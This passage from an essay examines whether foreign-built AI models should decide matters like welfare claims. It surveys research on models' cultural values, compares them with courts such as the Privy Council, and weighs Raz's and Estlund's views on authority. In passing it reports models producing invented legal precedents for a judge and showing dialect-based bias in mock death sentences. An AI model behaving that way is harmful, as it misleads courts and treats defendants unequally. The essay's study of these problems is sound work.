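Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, or they filter the answers before users see them. The Chinese company DeepSeek's products refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes similar gaps in Qwen, another Chinese model. American models also refuse some requests. OpenAI's o3-mini refused when Curl and colleagues asked it for existing laws that could inspire one aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI, but it answered readily when they asked about OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, a small model from Meta would never say whether homosexuality or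 abortion could be justified, and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic speakers, would not answer a question about national pride.

A country's censorship rules do not fully determine what its models will say. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to models from China, the United States and elsewhere. Some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes".

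Translation brings in assumptions too. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a system translating a Turkish sentence about a doctor into English has to choose between them, and older systems usually chose "he". Ethical terms cause similar trouble. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Oguine, Oguine and colleagues asked 14 AI experts in ten countries, including Jamaica, Ghana and Bangladesh, to define common ethical terms for their own cultures. Many described privacy as something a group holds together, and fairness as equal access and representation rather than equal results. Fourteen volunteers can't represent ten countries, but their answers show how a model could translate "privacy" correctly and still apply the wrong idea of it.

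A model's political answers can also change with the language of the question. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 topics and found such shifts. No language's answers leaned the same way on every topic, so a bilingual user could not predict which version of a question would get the more conservative answer.

### Measuring the distance to a country

Most researchers measure a model's norms by giving it a survey that people have already answered. They favour the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about religion, family, authority and similar subjects since 1981. In an early study from 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested a model on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

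In an invented example, a survey asks whether grown children owe their parents care in old age and offers four answers. Researchers ask a model the question 100 times and compare its answers with those of a national sample.

| Answer | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| Agree | 30% | 20% | 70% | 30% | 40 |
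| Disagree | 20% | 30% | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Strongly disagree | 10% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 100 percentage points, or 1.0. This total is the Wasserstein distance, and it means the model's answers would have to move one step on average to match the people's. The largest possible distance is three steps, from everyone strongly agreeing to everyone strongly disagreeing, so dividing by three gives 0.33 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). Unlike a measure that ignores the order of the answers, the Wasserstein distance counts a move from "strongly agree" to "agree" as smaller than a move to "strongly disagree". Researchers average the result over many questions and repeat the calculation for each country.

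Other studies place the models on a map of countries' values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two dimensions capture many of the differences between countries in the survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal freedom. Answers to ten questions are enough to place a country or a model on both dimensions.

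### What the surveys found

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on a cultural map and found them close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise in 2026 with twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese partnership. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half of the map. *More biases of AI models* (2026), from Why Evolution Is True, reports that The Economist put survey questions to 25 leading models and that most fell in the same half. But two DeepSeek models were at opposite ends of the traditional-to-secular scale, and one of them was very close to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

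A government that distrusts American norms may therefore not escape them by buying a Chinese model. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from the two countries, and all twenty answered more like the Americans than the Chinese. Czolgowski and Iyasele told three small models, from the United States, Poland and China, to answer as people of a given country, age, sex and education. None did best on its own country. The Chinese model did worst on Chinese people, with a distance of 0.436 between its answers and theirs, or about 1.3 steps on a question with four answers. It was by far the smallest of the three models, which may account for part of the gap.

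The most detailed recent comparison covers Europe. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put the European Social Survey's questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and DeepSeek. They compared the models' answers with those of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. To score agreement on each question, they divided the gap between a person's answer and the model's usual answer by the number of possible answers, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person chose 2 on a six-point scale and the model's usual answer was 5, the agreement was 0.5 (1 − 3/6).

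Swedes agreed most with the models and Bulgarians least, with a difference of 0.09, or about nine-tenths of a point on a ten-point question. The gaps between countries barely shrank when the researchers adjusted for education, income, religion and a dozen other characteristics, so the difference did not come from Sweden having, say, more graduates.

Within each country, the models' opinions were also closer to some people's than to others'. Agreement was higher among people with more education and more comfortable incomes, and lower among Muslims than in any other social group in the study. The gap between the people who felt most and least secure about their household income was 0.04, nearly half the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. A benefits office mostly serves people who are short of money, and their opinions tend to be further from the models' than the national average is.

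All these comparisons except the Chinese one used only or mainly English prompts. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini how justifiable various actions were, using each country's survey languages. Its answers changed with the language, but they still matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On divorce, abortion, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around typical Western values.

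However, the same model condemned tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims more severely than the public did in most countries, including Western ones. That severity probably comes more from post-training than from any culture. If it carried over into decisions, claimants would face unusual suspicion wherever they lived.

A model can also know a country's values without adopting them. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested whether four recent models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, could locate 40 countries on the values map. The models placed the countries well but were unreliable on how values there had changed. Earlier models did less well. PsyPost describes a study, using 103,680 answers from an AI system, in which models consistently overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries. A current model may thus know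 that grandparents on a particular island raise children, and still assume a nuclear family when nobody mentions the island's customs.

### Can a questionnaire measure a model?

A model's survey answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Nguyen and Ahmad gave each question in 30 versions, with neutral, friendly or combative instructions. Changing the tone alone moved one model 2.4 units on the map, as far as the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the noise from rewording and chance was larger than the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) questions whether a model has a stable cultural position.

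The general lean towards self-expression holds up better under this criticism than any model's exact position does. All ten models that had a position fell on that side under neutral instructions, and the friendly and combative versions moved them further that way on average. A buyer could reasonably say that a model leans towards self-expression, but not that it is closer to Denmark than to Canada.

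Comparisons between models may also be more reliable than the scores themselves. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible courses of action and recorded their choices. Changing the subject, the model's role or the language could move scores by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed roughly the same.

Even a questionnaire that produced steadier answers might not predict how a model behaves. Surveys of people rest on the assumption that someone who says men should do more housework will, at least sometimes, vote or act accordingly. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that this assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for a model, which might endorse a value when asked about it directly and then write text that conflicts with it. Economists distinguish between stated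 preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to models.

The few available figures show only a weak link between the values models state and how they act. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which the correlation between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task was below 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. In another study they discuss, the typical correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its completions of stories about concrete situations was 0.04. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists further studies in which stated and revealed values diverged. The survey findings are therefore good evidence of the opinions models express by default, but weak evidence of how they would handle a grandmother's claim.

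### Advice and decisions

Some researchers ask models for advice instead of giving them a questionnaire. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or move abroad as the eldest child. The fictional users came from ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting family and group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and the study compared these scores with World Values Survey responses from each country.

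One dilemma concerned a woman's career after marriage. Indian survey answers on the matching topic came to 2.08 on the five-point scale. If a model's advice to an Indian user scored 3.9, the gap would be 1.82 points in favour of the individual. The average gap across all 840 answers was 0.76. Nigeria had the largest, at 1.85, and India's was 0.82. Advice on marriage and women's work was furthest from local opinion. The models' advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

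Japan was the only country where the advice put the group first more than local opinion did, by 0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models had absorbed an outdated stereotype of the Japanese. The models could also have produced this result by giving everyone the same moderately individualist advice. Japan had the most individualist survey answers of the ten countries and Nigeria the least, so such advice would be less individualist than Japan's answers and far more individualist than Nigeria's. But the models did adjust their advice when users named their country, so uniform advice cannot fully explain the results.

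The size of these gaps is also uncertain. A survey answer about divorce in general is a rough guide to what a country's people would tell a particular unhappy couple, and the two models' scores were only moderately correlated (0.58). Still, the study is closer to real use than a questionnaire, and it found a lean in the same direction.

Sentencing tests have shown that models can treat people differently even when the models aren't asked about values. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models statements by hypothetical murder defendants, some in African American English and some in standard American English, with no other information about the defendants. The models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the speakers of standard American English. Those models are now old, and the bias was between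 two groups of Americans. But the same models expressed favourable opinions of Black people when researchers asked directly, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the bias.

Neither kind of test settles what would happen in the benefits office. A closer test would give several models the same vague statute and a set of claims that differ only in the country and the family arrangement, then count how many claims each model refuses.

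### Where foreign models already take part

Judges have used foreign models in at least two Latin American countries. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic boy's treatment. He asked ChatGPT whether the boy was exempt from the fees, whether such fees were a barrier to care and whether claims like this one should succeed. Its answers, which concerned both the law and what counts as an unfair obstacle, favoured the boy. Padilla ruled the same way and included the exchange in his judgment. He also gave his own legal reasons, and said that the tool helped him draft more quickly.

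Curl and colleagues report that a judge in Brazil issued a ruling drafted with ChatGPT that cited precedents which did not exist. The model wrote the text, and the judge took responsibility for it. The invented precedents are factual errors that would be wrong in any country, but they suggest that nobody checked the draft closely. A judge who overlooks an invented case could also overlook a foreign assumption about families or fault.

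In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested a tool that uses a model from OpenAI, an American company, to condense the transcripts of asylum interviews. Officials still made the decisions. The ministry's evaluation found that the tool saved about 23 minutes per case, and that about 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Asylum decisions often depend on whether an official believes the applicant's story, so leaving out a detail can matter as much as getting one wrong.

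Social media companies go further and let software make the first decision. Meta's automated systems remove posts in countries whose people had no part in writing its rules, and users can appeal afterwards. Meta is a private company, but for many people its platforms are the main place for public argument. During the fighting between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021, it had an automated detector for hostile speech in Arabic and none for Hebrew. BSR, a consultancy Meta hired to review its conduct, reported in 2022 that the company had removed too much Arabic content. One likely reason was that Meta's rules followed American law on which organisations count as terrorist. These detectors were simpler than today's language models, but they applied a foreign standard to more political speech than any court could review.

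Judges in the United States also consult language models, but in their case American companies built the models. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked several models whether "landscaping" ordinarily includes installing an in-ground trampoline. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object that no amount of data on usage can settle how a legal term applies. Whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a pushchair, for example, depends partly on what harm the ban should prevent. A Jamaican official who asked an American model what "household" ordinarily means would face a further problem, because the answer would be based largely on how people elsewhere use the word.

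Content moderation is the only one of the four uses outside the builder's own country in which software alone makes a decision. The judges in Colombia and Brazil signed their rulings, and British officials decided the asylum claims. None of these cases shows that a language model built abroad has made the final decision on a prison sentence, an asylum claim or a welfare payment, but they don't rule it out, because officials who rely on a model do not always say so. The public learned what Padilla had asked ChatGPT only because he included it in his judgment.

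## The case that better decisions are enough

Turning down a foreign model because it is foreign can hurt the people it would have served. Suppose the island's officials refuse 120 deserving claims a year, and a rented model would refuse 50. Keeping the officials then means that 70 more deserving people miss out on a grant each year. A supporter of the competence defence can admit that the model's norms come from abroad and still ask why those 70 should miss out to keep the decision-maker local.

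### Raz on what authority is for

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave this argument its best-known form in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He started from the example of two people in a quarrel who ask an arbitrator to weigh the reasons that already apply to them, such as what each promised and lost, and agree to do as she decides. If they went back to those reasons whenever they disliked a ruling, they would gain nothing by asking her.

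Raz thought that courts and governments earn their authority in much the same way. According to his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate for people who would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Those reasons apply whether or not people recognise them. A diabetic has a reason to avoid sugar even if no doctor has told him so.

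The thesis doesn't make nationality or consent a condition of authority. But Raz applied it person by person and subject by subject, so an authority often has less power than it claims. In one of his examples, a villager who has lived beside a river all his life may not have to defer to the government about navigating or conserving it. Raz later added that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. For example, a matchmaker with an excellent record still has no right to choose anyone's husband.

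In the benefits office, the thesis applies first to the officials, who have a duty to pay the people the legislature meant to help. If accepting the model's answers would let them pay more of those people than reading the forms themselves, they should accept the answers. Claimants also have a reason to go along with a system that sends money to the people entitled to it. This argument assumes that the model decides better and that everyone involved means the same thing by "better".

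### A specialist court for small places

In April 2025, Lord Hodge, then deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, told Commonwealth lawyers in Malta about the practical benefits of the Privy Council (Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, 2025). He said that each country should make a pragmatic judgement about its own interests and that he had not come to promote the court. The court's British judges come from the top of their profession and have long experience of public and commercial law. Small jurisdictions have few such specialists, but their cases can be enormous. He had recently heard a Cayman Islands appeal about $2 billion of clients' money that fund managers had put into Bernard Madoff's fraud, and another in which Chinese cement companies disputed a joint venture.

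He also argued that a respected final court assures investors that the law will protect them, which helps a small economy grow. He quoted David Doyle, a judge in the Cayman Islands' financial court, who wrote that the Privy Council's role there "increases international investor confidence". Neither man gave figures, and the Privy Council hears appeals from Doyle's own court.

A 2024 case is some evidence of the Privy Council's standing in commercial law. In an appeal from the Virgin Islands, the court ruled that the English Court of Appeal had made a mistake about insolvency, and it directed English courts to follow the correction. But most of its judges also sit in the UK Supreme Court, so this partly reflects their authority in the UK.

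Raz's thesis supports the argument from expertise better than the argument from investors. A shareholder in a Cayman company has good reason to want judges who know company law. A Cayman shop assistant benefits from investors' confidence only indirectly, through jobs and public revenue, and that confidence is no evidence of how well London judges would handle a dispute over family customs. Lord Hodge himself said that a regional court, or foreign judges sitting on a local court, could provide the same kind of help. The Indian politicians who praised the Privy Council's skill in 1949 still ended its jurisdiction.

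### Models on the bench

To test whether models decide better than human judges, researchers have given them cases that judges have already decided. In *Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that others had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal by a man convicted of aiding war crimes. The experimenters varied whether an earlier ruling supported or undermined the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful or had ridiculed the tribunal.

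The defendant's attitude should have made no legal difference, but the judges were more lenient to the remorseful man and showed no measurable tendency to follow the earlier ruling. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling regardless of the defendant's attitude. When that ruling supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of the judges.

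A later study, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary case. A passenger badly hurt in a car crash could recover $750,000 for pain and similar harm under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the sum at $250,000. The judge had to choose which state's law to apply. In some versions, a Wyoming rule required the law of the state where the crash happened. In others, a looser South Dakota standard required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The study's expected answer under that standard was the law of the state where both people lived. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the 61 federal judges.

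The judges' supposed errors tended to favor the victim, however. Nebraska law, which let the victim recover in full, was the expected answer for 54% of the judges, but 69% chose it. They may have thought the cap unjust. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, and Kansas's own court did so in 2019, soon after the judges took part. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. Someone who wants judges to follow the letter of the law will conclude that GPT-5 did better, but someone who wants them to soften unjust rules may prefer the judges who departed from the expected answer.

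Law students who took the war-crimes test also followed precedent more closely than the judges did. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

Models also seem to have trouble weighing a rule against the justice of a case. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments, collecting about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the law, while people balanced the two. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, but GPT-5's perfect score gives no sign that newer ones bend rules more readily. An official who reads the word "household" in light of a hardship grant's purpose needs to balance law and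 justice in this way.

Criminal sentencing often has no agreed answer to test a model against, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average sentence given by 123 retired judges as its benchmark. The judges and several models sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

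This result is less impressive than it sounds. If three judges give sentences of four, six and eight years, their average is six, and they miss it by 1.3 years on average. A model that always gives seven years misses it by only one year, so it counts as more accurate than the judges. In a country where judges average ten years for the same crime, the same model would be less accurate, missing by three years, even though its sentences hadn't changed.

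A better test needs an answer that the people concerned have chosen themselves. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took such answers from signed contracts. They hid a term that the parties had negotiated and asked laypeople, lawyers and models to predict it from the rest of the document. Laypeople were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but their accuracy fell to about 60% when it was unusual. That was still better than any human group managed.

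This is strong evidence of competence, because the answers came from the parties' own words. It also suggests that a foreign model would do worst on arrangements like the grandmother's, which are ordinary on her island but may look unusual to the model.

Some lawyers think a decision can be defective even if its outcome is right. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) imagines a creature that predicts a judge's every word from patterns in earlier texts. If someone asks why Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, the creature can only point to those patterns, which don't justify the payment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would let it replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast needs no moral justification. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), a senior English judge, raises a similar worry in her lecture *Artificial Reason and Algorithmic Process*. She argues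 that even if AI perfectly predicted judges' decisions, nobody would be judging.

Posner complains that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Someone who thinks better decisions are enough can reply that this is sometimes true of human judges too. In the war-crimes experiment, sympathy affected the judges' decisions, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. If unstated reasons disqualify a model, they should also count against some judges.

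### Models as moral advisers

Studies of moral advice come closer to the questions the benefits office faces. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They showed GPT-4 one of his replies so it could imitate his style, then had it answer other readers' letters. In a pilot study, 187 people, including clergy, academics and business students, judged Appiah's and GPT-4's answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the two about equally useful, and when they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

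The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups. In the group that saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% of choices favoured a human adviser over an AI. The other two groups read Appiah's answers and the AI's, and 53.2% favoured Appiah's when the sources were labelled, compared with 46.3% when they weren't. The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is hard to interpret, because the first group said whom they would rather ask and the others said which answer was more useful. The difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups is a cleaner measure of the label's effect.

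A study by Danica Dillion and colleagues found a larger advantage for AI. Scientific American reports that 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

High ratings don't prove that advice is right. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an earlier study that compared ChatGPT with undergraduates, attributes the model's high scores to its writing style. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with moral arguments they believed a human had written, whoever the real author was. The raters also brought their own values. Meincke and colleagues recruited their academics from universities in the United States and Europe, and advice those academics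 found wise about an ageing parent might seem heartless in Nigeria. And unlike a reader of The Ethicist, a refused claimant can't ignore the decision.

There is a mathematical argument that a model could become a better moral judge than the people it learned from. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, trace it to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If three people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such people, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

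But the theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is wrong more often than right. If each foreign rater gave the islanders' answer about households only 40% of the time, the majority of three raters would match the islanders 35.2% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 2%. Hiring more of the same raters would therefore make the model wrong more often by the island's standard. Schuster and Kilov doubt that the theorem's favorable result extends to disputed moral questions at all.

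### A thousand claims

An invented example shows how the choice of standard can decide which of two decision-makers is more competent. The benefits office receives 1,000 claims. On 900 of them, the model's foreign standard and the island's standard give the same answer. On the other 100, which involve families like the grandmother's, the standards conflict. The model gets 855 of the 900 right and follows the foreign standard in 90 of the 100. Local officers get 792 of the 900 right and follow the local standard in 90 of the 100.

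| | Model | Local officers |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the standards agree (of 900) | 855 | 792 |
| Conflicting claims decided by the foreign standard | 90 | 10 |
| Conflicting claims decided by the local standard | 10 | 90 |
| Total right by the foreign standard | 945 (94.5%) | 802 (80.2%) |
| Total right by the local standard | 865 (86.5%) | 882 (88.2%) |

The model wins easily by the foreign standard and narrowly loses by the local one. Both calculations are correct, and more data would not settle the matter because the results rest on different standards. Someone has to choose a standard before anyone can measure competence, so a vendor who advertises 94.5% accuracy has already chosen one.

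The local officers' lead depends on how often the standards conflict. At the same rates of success, the model would outperform the officers by the local standard too if no more than 80 of the 1,000 claims were in dispute. With all 100 in dispute, it would outperform them if better instructions led it to follow the local standard in 28 of those claims instead of 10. The competence defence can therefore hold despite some disagreement about values. But the office would need someone who knows the local standard to write those instructions, or even to count the disputed claims.

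The best arrangement by the local standard would be for the model to decide the 900 claims and the officers to decide the 100. Together they would get 945 right. But the two groups are hard to tell apart in advance.

Even technical-sounding words like "reliable" can hide a choice of standard. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare how courts in China and in common-law countries such as Britain and Australia talk about AI. The common-law courts consider AI reliable if it is accurate in the particular case, and the parties can contest that accuracy. Chinese courts care more about reliability across the whole system, under central supervision. A model that wrongly treated every informal foster family the same way might do well by the Chinese standard and badly by the common-law one.

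The local standard can be wrong. Suppose the island's custom counted a grandson as part of the household but not a granddaughter. Someone could defend the foreign standard as fairer to children, and this would be consistent with Raz's thesis, since people can be mistaken about their own reasons. But they would have to argue that it is fairer, because the accuracy figures don't measure fairness.

### "What makes you boss?"

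In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people may know them better than others, but he denies that this entitles those people to rule. His reply to anyone who claims power because they know better is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who is good with money might run a family's budget better than the family does, but that doesn't give her the right to take their bank card.

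Estlund argues that a justification for power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. A claim to know best rarely meets this standard, because reasonable people disagree about who knows best. He also says that a well-educated group might share hidden biases that outweigh the benefits of its education. This worry has some basis for AI models, since Wightman and colleagues found that in Europe the models agreed most with educated, financially comfortable people.

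Schuster and Kilov draw a related distinction between two good reasons to accept a decision. People can accept a surgeon's decision because she is probably right, and an election result because the procedure was fair, even if the wrong candidate won. They argue that current methods of training AI on human values give people neither kind of reason to accept its judgments on morally controversial questions.

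A follower of Raz would answer that, under his thesis, knowledge alone was never enough for authority. The neighbour fails his test because a family has reason to run its own affairs. An authority must also be able to improve what people do, which it can't if they ignore it. AI may have trouble meeting this condition. In the experiments reported in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, the more a court used AI, the less people treated its ruling as law.

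Raz's followers, however, think Estlund's question has an answer when following someone would help people do what they ought to do. If only one passenger in a lifeboat can navigate, the others should steer where she tells them. Estlund can accept this example too, because he argues that people can come under an authority without consenting if it would be wrong of them to refuse. His example is a flight attendant who directs passengers to help the injured after a crash.

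Raz's side can also point out that, on the 900 claims where the standards agree, meeting Estlund's requirement by keeping the local officers means 63 more wrong decisions. The people affected might reasonably ask why they should get a wrong answer because somebody else objects to the model. Estlund's objection is stronger on the other 100 claims, where the islanders may have reason to define a household themselves, even if this makes the decisions somewhat less accurate. Raz's own condition about deciding for oneself could support them.

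### When the standard is shared

The competence defence works best when people agree on what counts as a right answer and can check it. Schuster and Kilov give the example of two dermatologists who disagree about whether a mole is cancerous. A biopsy can settle their disagreement, but no test can settle a moral dispute in the same way. If a foreign model finds more cancers with no more false alarms, its origin gives a patient no reason to prefer a worse diagnosis. But the model's accuracy doesn't settle whether an elderly patient should endure the treatment, which is partly a moral question.

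Arithmetic is the easiest case. If a statute bases a grant on income over the past 12 months, there is one correct total, and a model that adds more accurately than a tired official should do the adding. The statute should already define what counts as income.

Fraud is an intermediate case. Whether a claimant forged a payslip is a question of fact, and almost everyone agrees that forgery is wrong. But the office must also decide how much suspicion justifies an accusation. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 claims are fraudulent. On a strict setting, a detector catches 18 of them and wrongly accuses 60 honest people. On a lenient setting, it catches 12 and wrongly accuses 10. The strict setting makes more mistakes, 62 compared with 18, but an official who thinks a missed fraud is ten times as bad as a false accusation would still choose it. A developer abroad who picks the default setting is therefore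 deciding for the island how to weigh missed frauds against false accusations.

People seem to make a similar distinction. In an experiment reported in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants had a stronger preference for AI in checking that others had followed moral rules than in making the moral decision (46.9 against 34.5 on average).

The benefits office could divide the work the same way, with the model doing the sums and checking for forged payslips, and an official deciding cases where the household is disputed. But nothing on the grandmother's form marks it as a dispute, and a model that applied the foreign standard would probably treat it as routine.

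## The case that an outsider judges more fairly

According to the distance defence, a decision-maker from elsewhere is fairer because it has no local ties, fears or grudges. Even an official who is good at the job may treat the grandmother unfairly because he is a cousin of a neighbour she has quarrelled with, fears for his post if he pays a family that campaigned for the opposition, or looks down on people of her church.

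An outsider avoids local ties by living elsewhere. It is also safe from local pressure if the island's government does not pay it and cannot dismiss it. Distance is less likely to remove prejudice. A foreign judge who has never heard of a feud between two villages may still share the majority's low opinion of women, poor people or gay people.

### Where everyone knows everyone

Before he became a judge in Scotland, Lord Hodge sat on the appeal courts of Jersey and Guernsey. Since 1964 both islands have staffed those courts with senior lawyers from the British mainland. In his Malta speech for the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, he said this avoids a problem in small communities, where everyone in law and politics knows everyone else. He added that the Privy Council could interpret a country's constitution while being "immune from political pressures" there.

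Thomas (2022), in *Should the Commonwealth Caribbean Abolish Appeals to the Privy Council?*, describes the same worry in larger countries. Caribbean politics is bitterly partisan, and rival parties often fight in court and in elections at the same time. Judges and politicians tend to come from the same small elites, and former ministers and attorneys general often become senior judges. Some voters distrust local judges for this reason. Thomas, a barrister, takes the argument seriously but thinks the Caribbean Court of Justice has answered it by repeatedly ruling against governments.

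### Protestants in the Irish Free State

Like the French Canadians, many Protestants in the Irish Free State saw the Privy Council as protection against a majority. Protestants numbered just over 200,000 in 1926, a third fewer than in 1911, in a population of nearly three million. Mohr's *The Privy Council Appeal as a Minority Safeguard for the Protestant Community* describes how they came to rely on London. The day after British and Irish negotiators signed the treaty of 1921, a Protestant delegation complained to the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, that it offered them nothing. He replied that they would have the appeal to the Privy Council. The British had not stressed this purpose to the Irish side, so Irish ministers later suspected them of inventing it to preserve the appeal.

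In 1930 the two archbishops of the Protestant Church of Ireland protested against plans to end appeals. They pointed out that "the present government will not always be in office", though they did not accuse its ministers of wanting to harm Protestants. Ministers answered that Protestants were well represented among Irish judges and that hardly any Protestants wanted the appeal. Mohr disputes the second claim and shows that religious tension persisted. Also in 1930, a committee in County Mayo refused to accept Letitia Dunbar-Harrison, a Protestant, as a librarian, although the national appointments body had recommended her.

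The appeal did little for them in practice. Irish governments thwarted the Privy Council at least four times in the 1920s. In 1926, for instance, they rushed a land act through parliament to stop an appeal before the London judges could decide it. The barrister Hughes, in *National Sovereignty and Judicial Autonomy in the British Commonwealth of Nations* (1931), called the appeal a "trap" for minorities. A minority that won in London would anger the majority by appealing and get a judgment that nobody enforced. Faith in the court might also distract it from seeking political influence at home.

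Mohr replies that a government could make this argument about enforcement against any court, since no court has an army. He adds that ignoring judgments made the Protestants' fears more reasonable. But the argument did persuade several prominent Protestants to stop supporting the appeal. In 1935, in a dispute over fishing rights, the London judges accepted that Ireland had the power to end appeals, as Privy Council Papers' *Irish Free State* explains. A distant court can protect a minority from its government only if that government obeys the court's judgments.

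### Māori litigants and Canadian women

Māori litigants found the Privy Council more useful, but not always. Baragwanath credits the Privy Council of the early 1900s with correcting New Zealand judges who had put colonists' interests ahead of Māori rights. He is much harsher about its 1941 ruling that courts could not enforce the Treaty of Waitangi. He complains that nobody in that case discussed why judges should develop the common law to benefit people like themselves but not the Māori claimants.

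In 1993 the New Zealand Māori Council lost an appeal over broadcasting and the protection of the Māori language. But the judges relied on the government's promises about its plans, and warned that breaking them without good reason could bring the government back to court. Baragwanath thinks this turned unenforceable promises into ones the government could hardly break.

An outside judge can also notice unfairness that local judges miss through habit. In *Taito*, a 2002 criminal case, the defendants had a right to appeal against their convictions but could not afford lawyers. Three judges of New Zealand's Court of Appeal refused them legal aid without meeting to discuss the merits. The court then dismissed their appeals without giving reasons or letting them attend, although a defendant who could pay for a lawyer always got a hearing. The Privy Council condemned the practice as arbitrary.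 New Zealand's judges may have felt no hostility to these men, but they were used to a routine that looked plainly unfair to someone who had never worked with it.

Canadian women won their best-known victory at the Privy Council in London. Five women from Alberta asked whether women were among the "qualified persons" whom the government could appoint to Canada's Senate. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that they were not, because the drafters of the 1867 constitution would not have meant to include them. The Privy Council overturned that ruling in October 1929, in what Canadians call the Persons case. Lord Sankey wrote that the exclusion of women from public office was "a relic of days more barbarous than ours", and he compared the constitution to a living tree that could grow.

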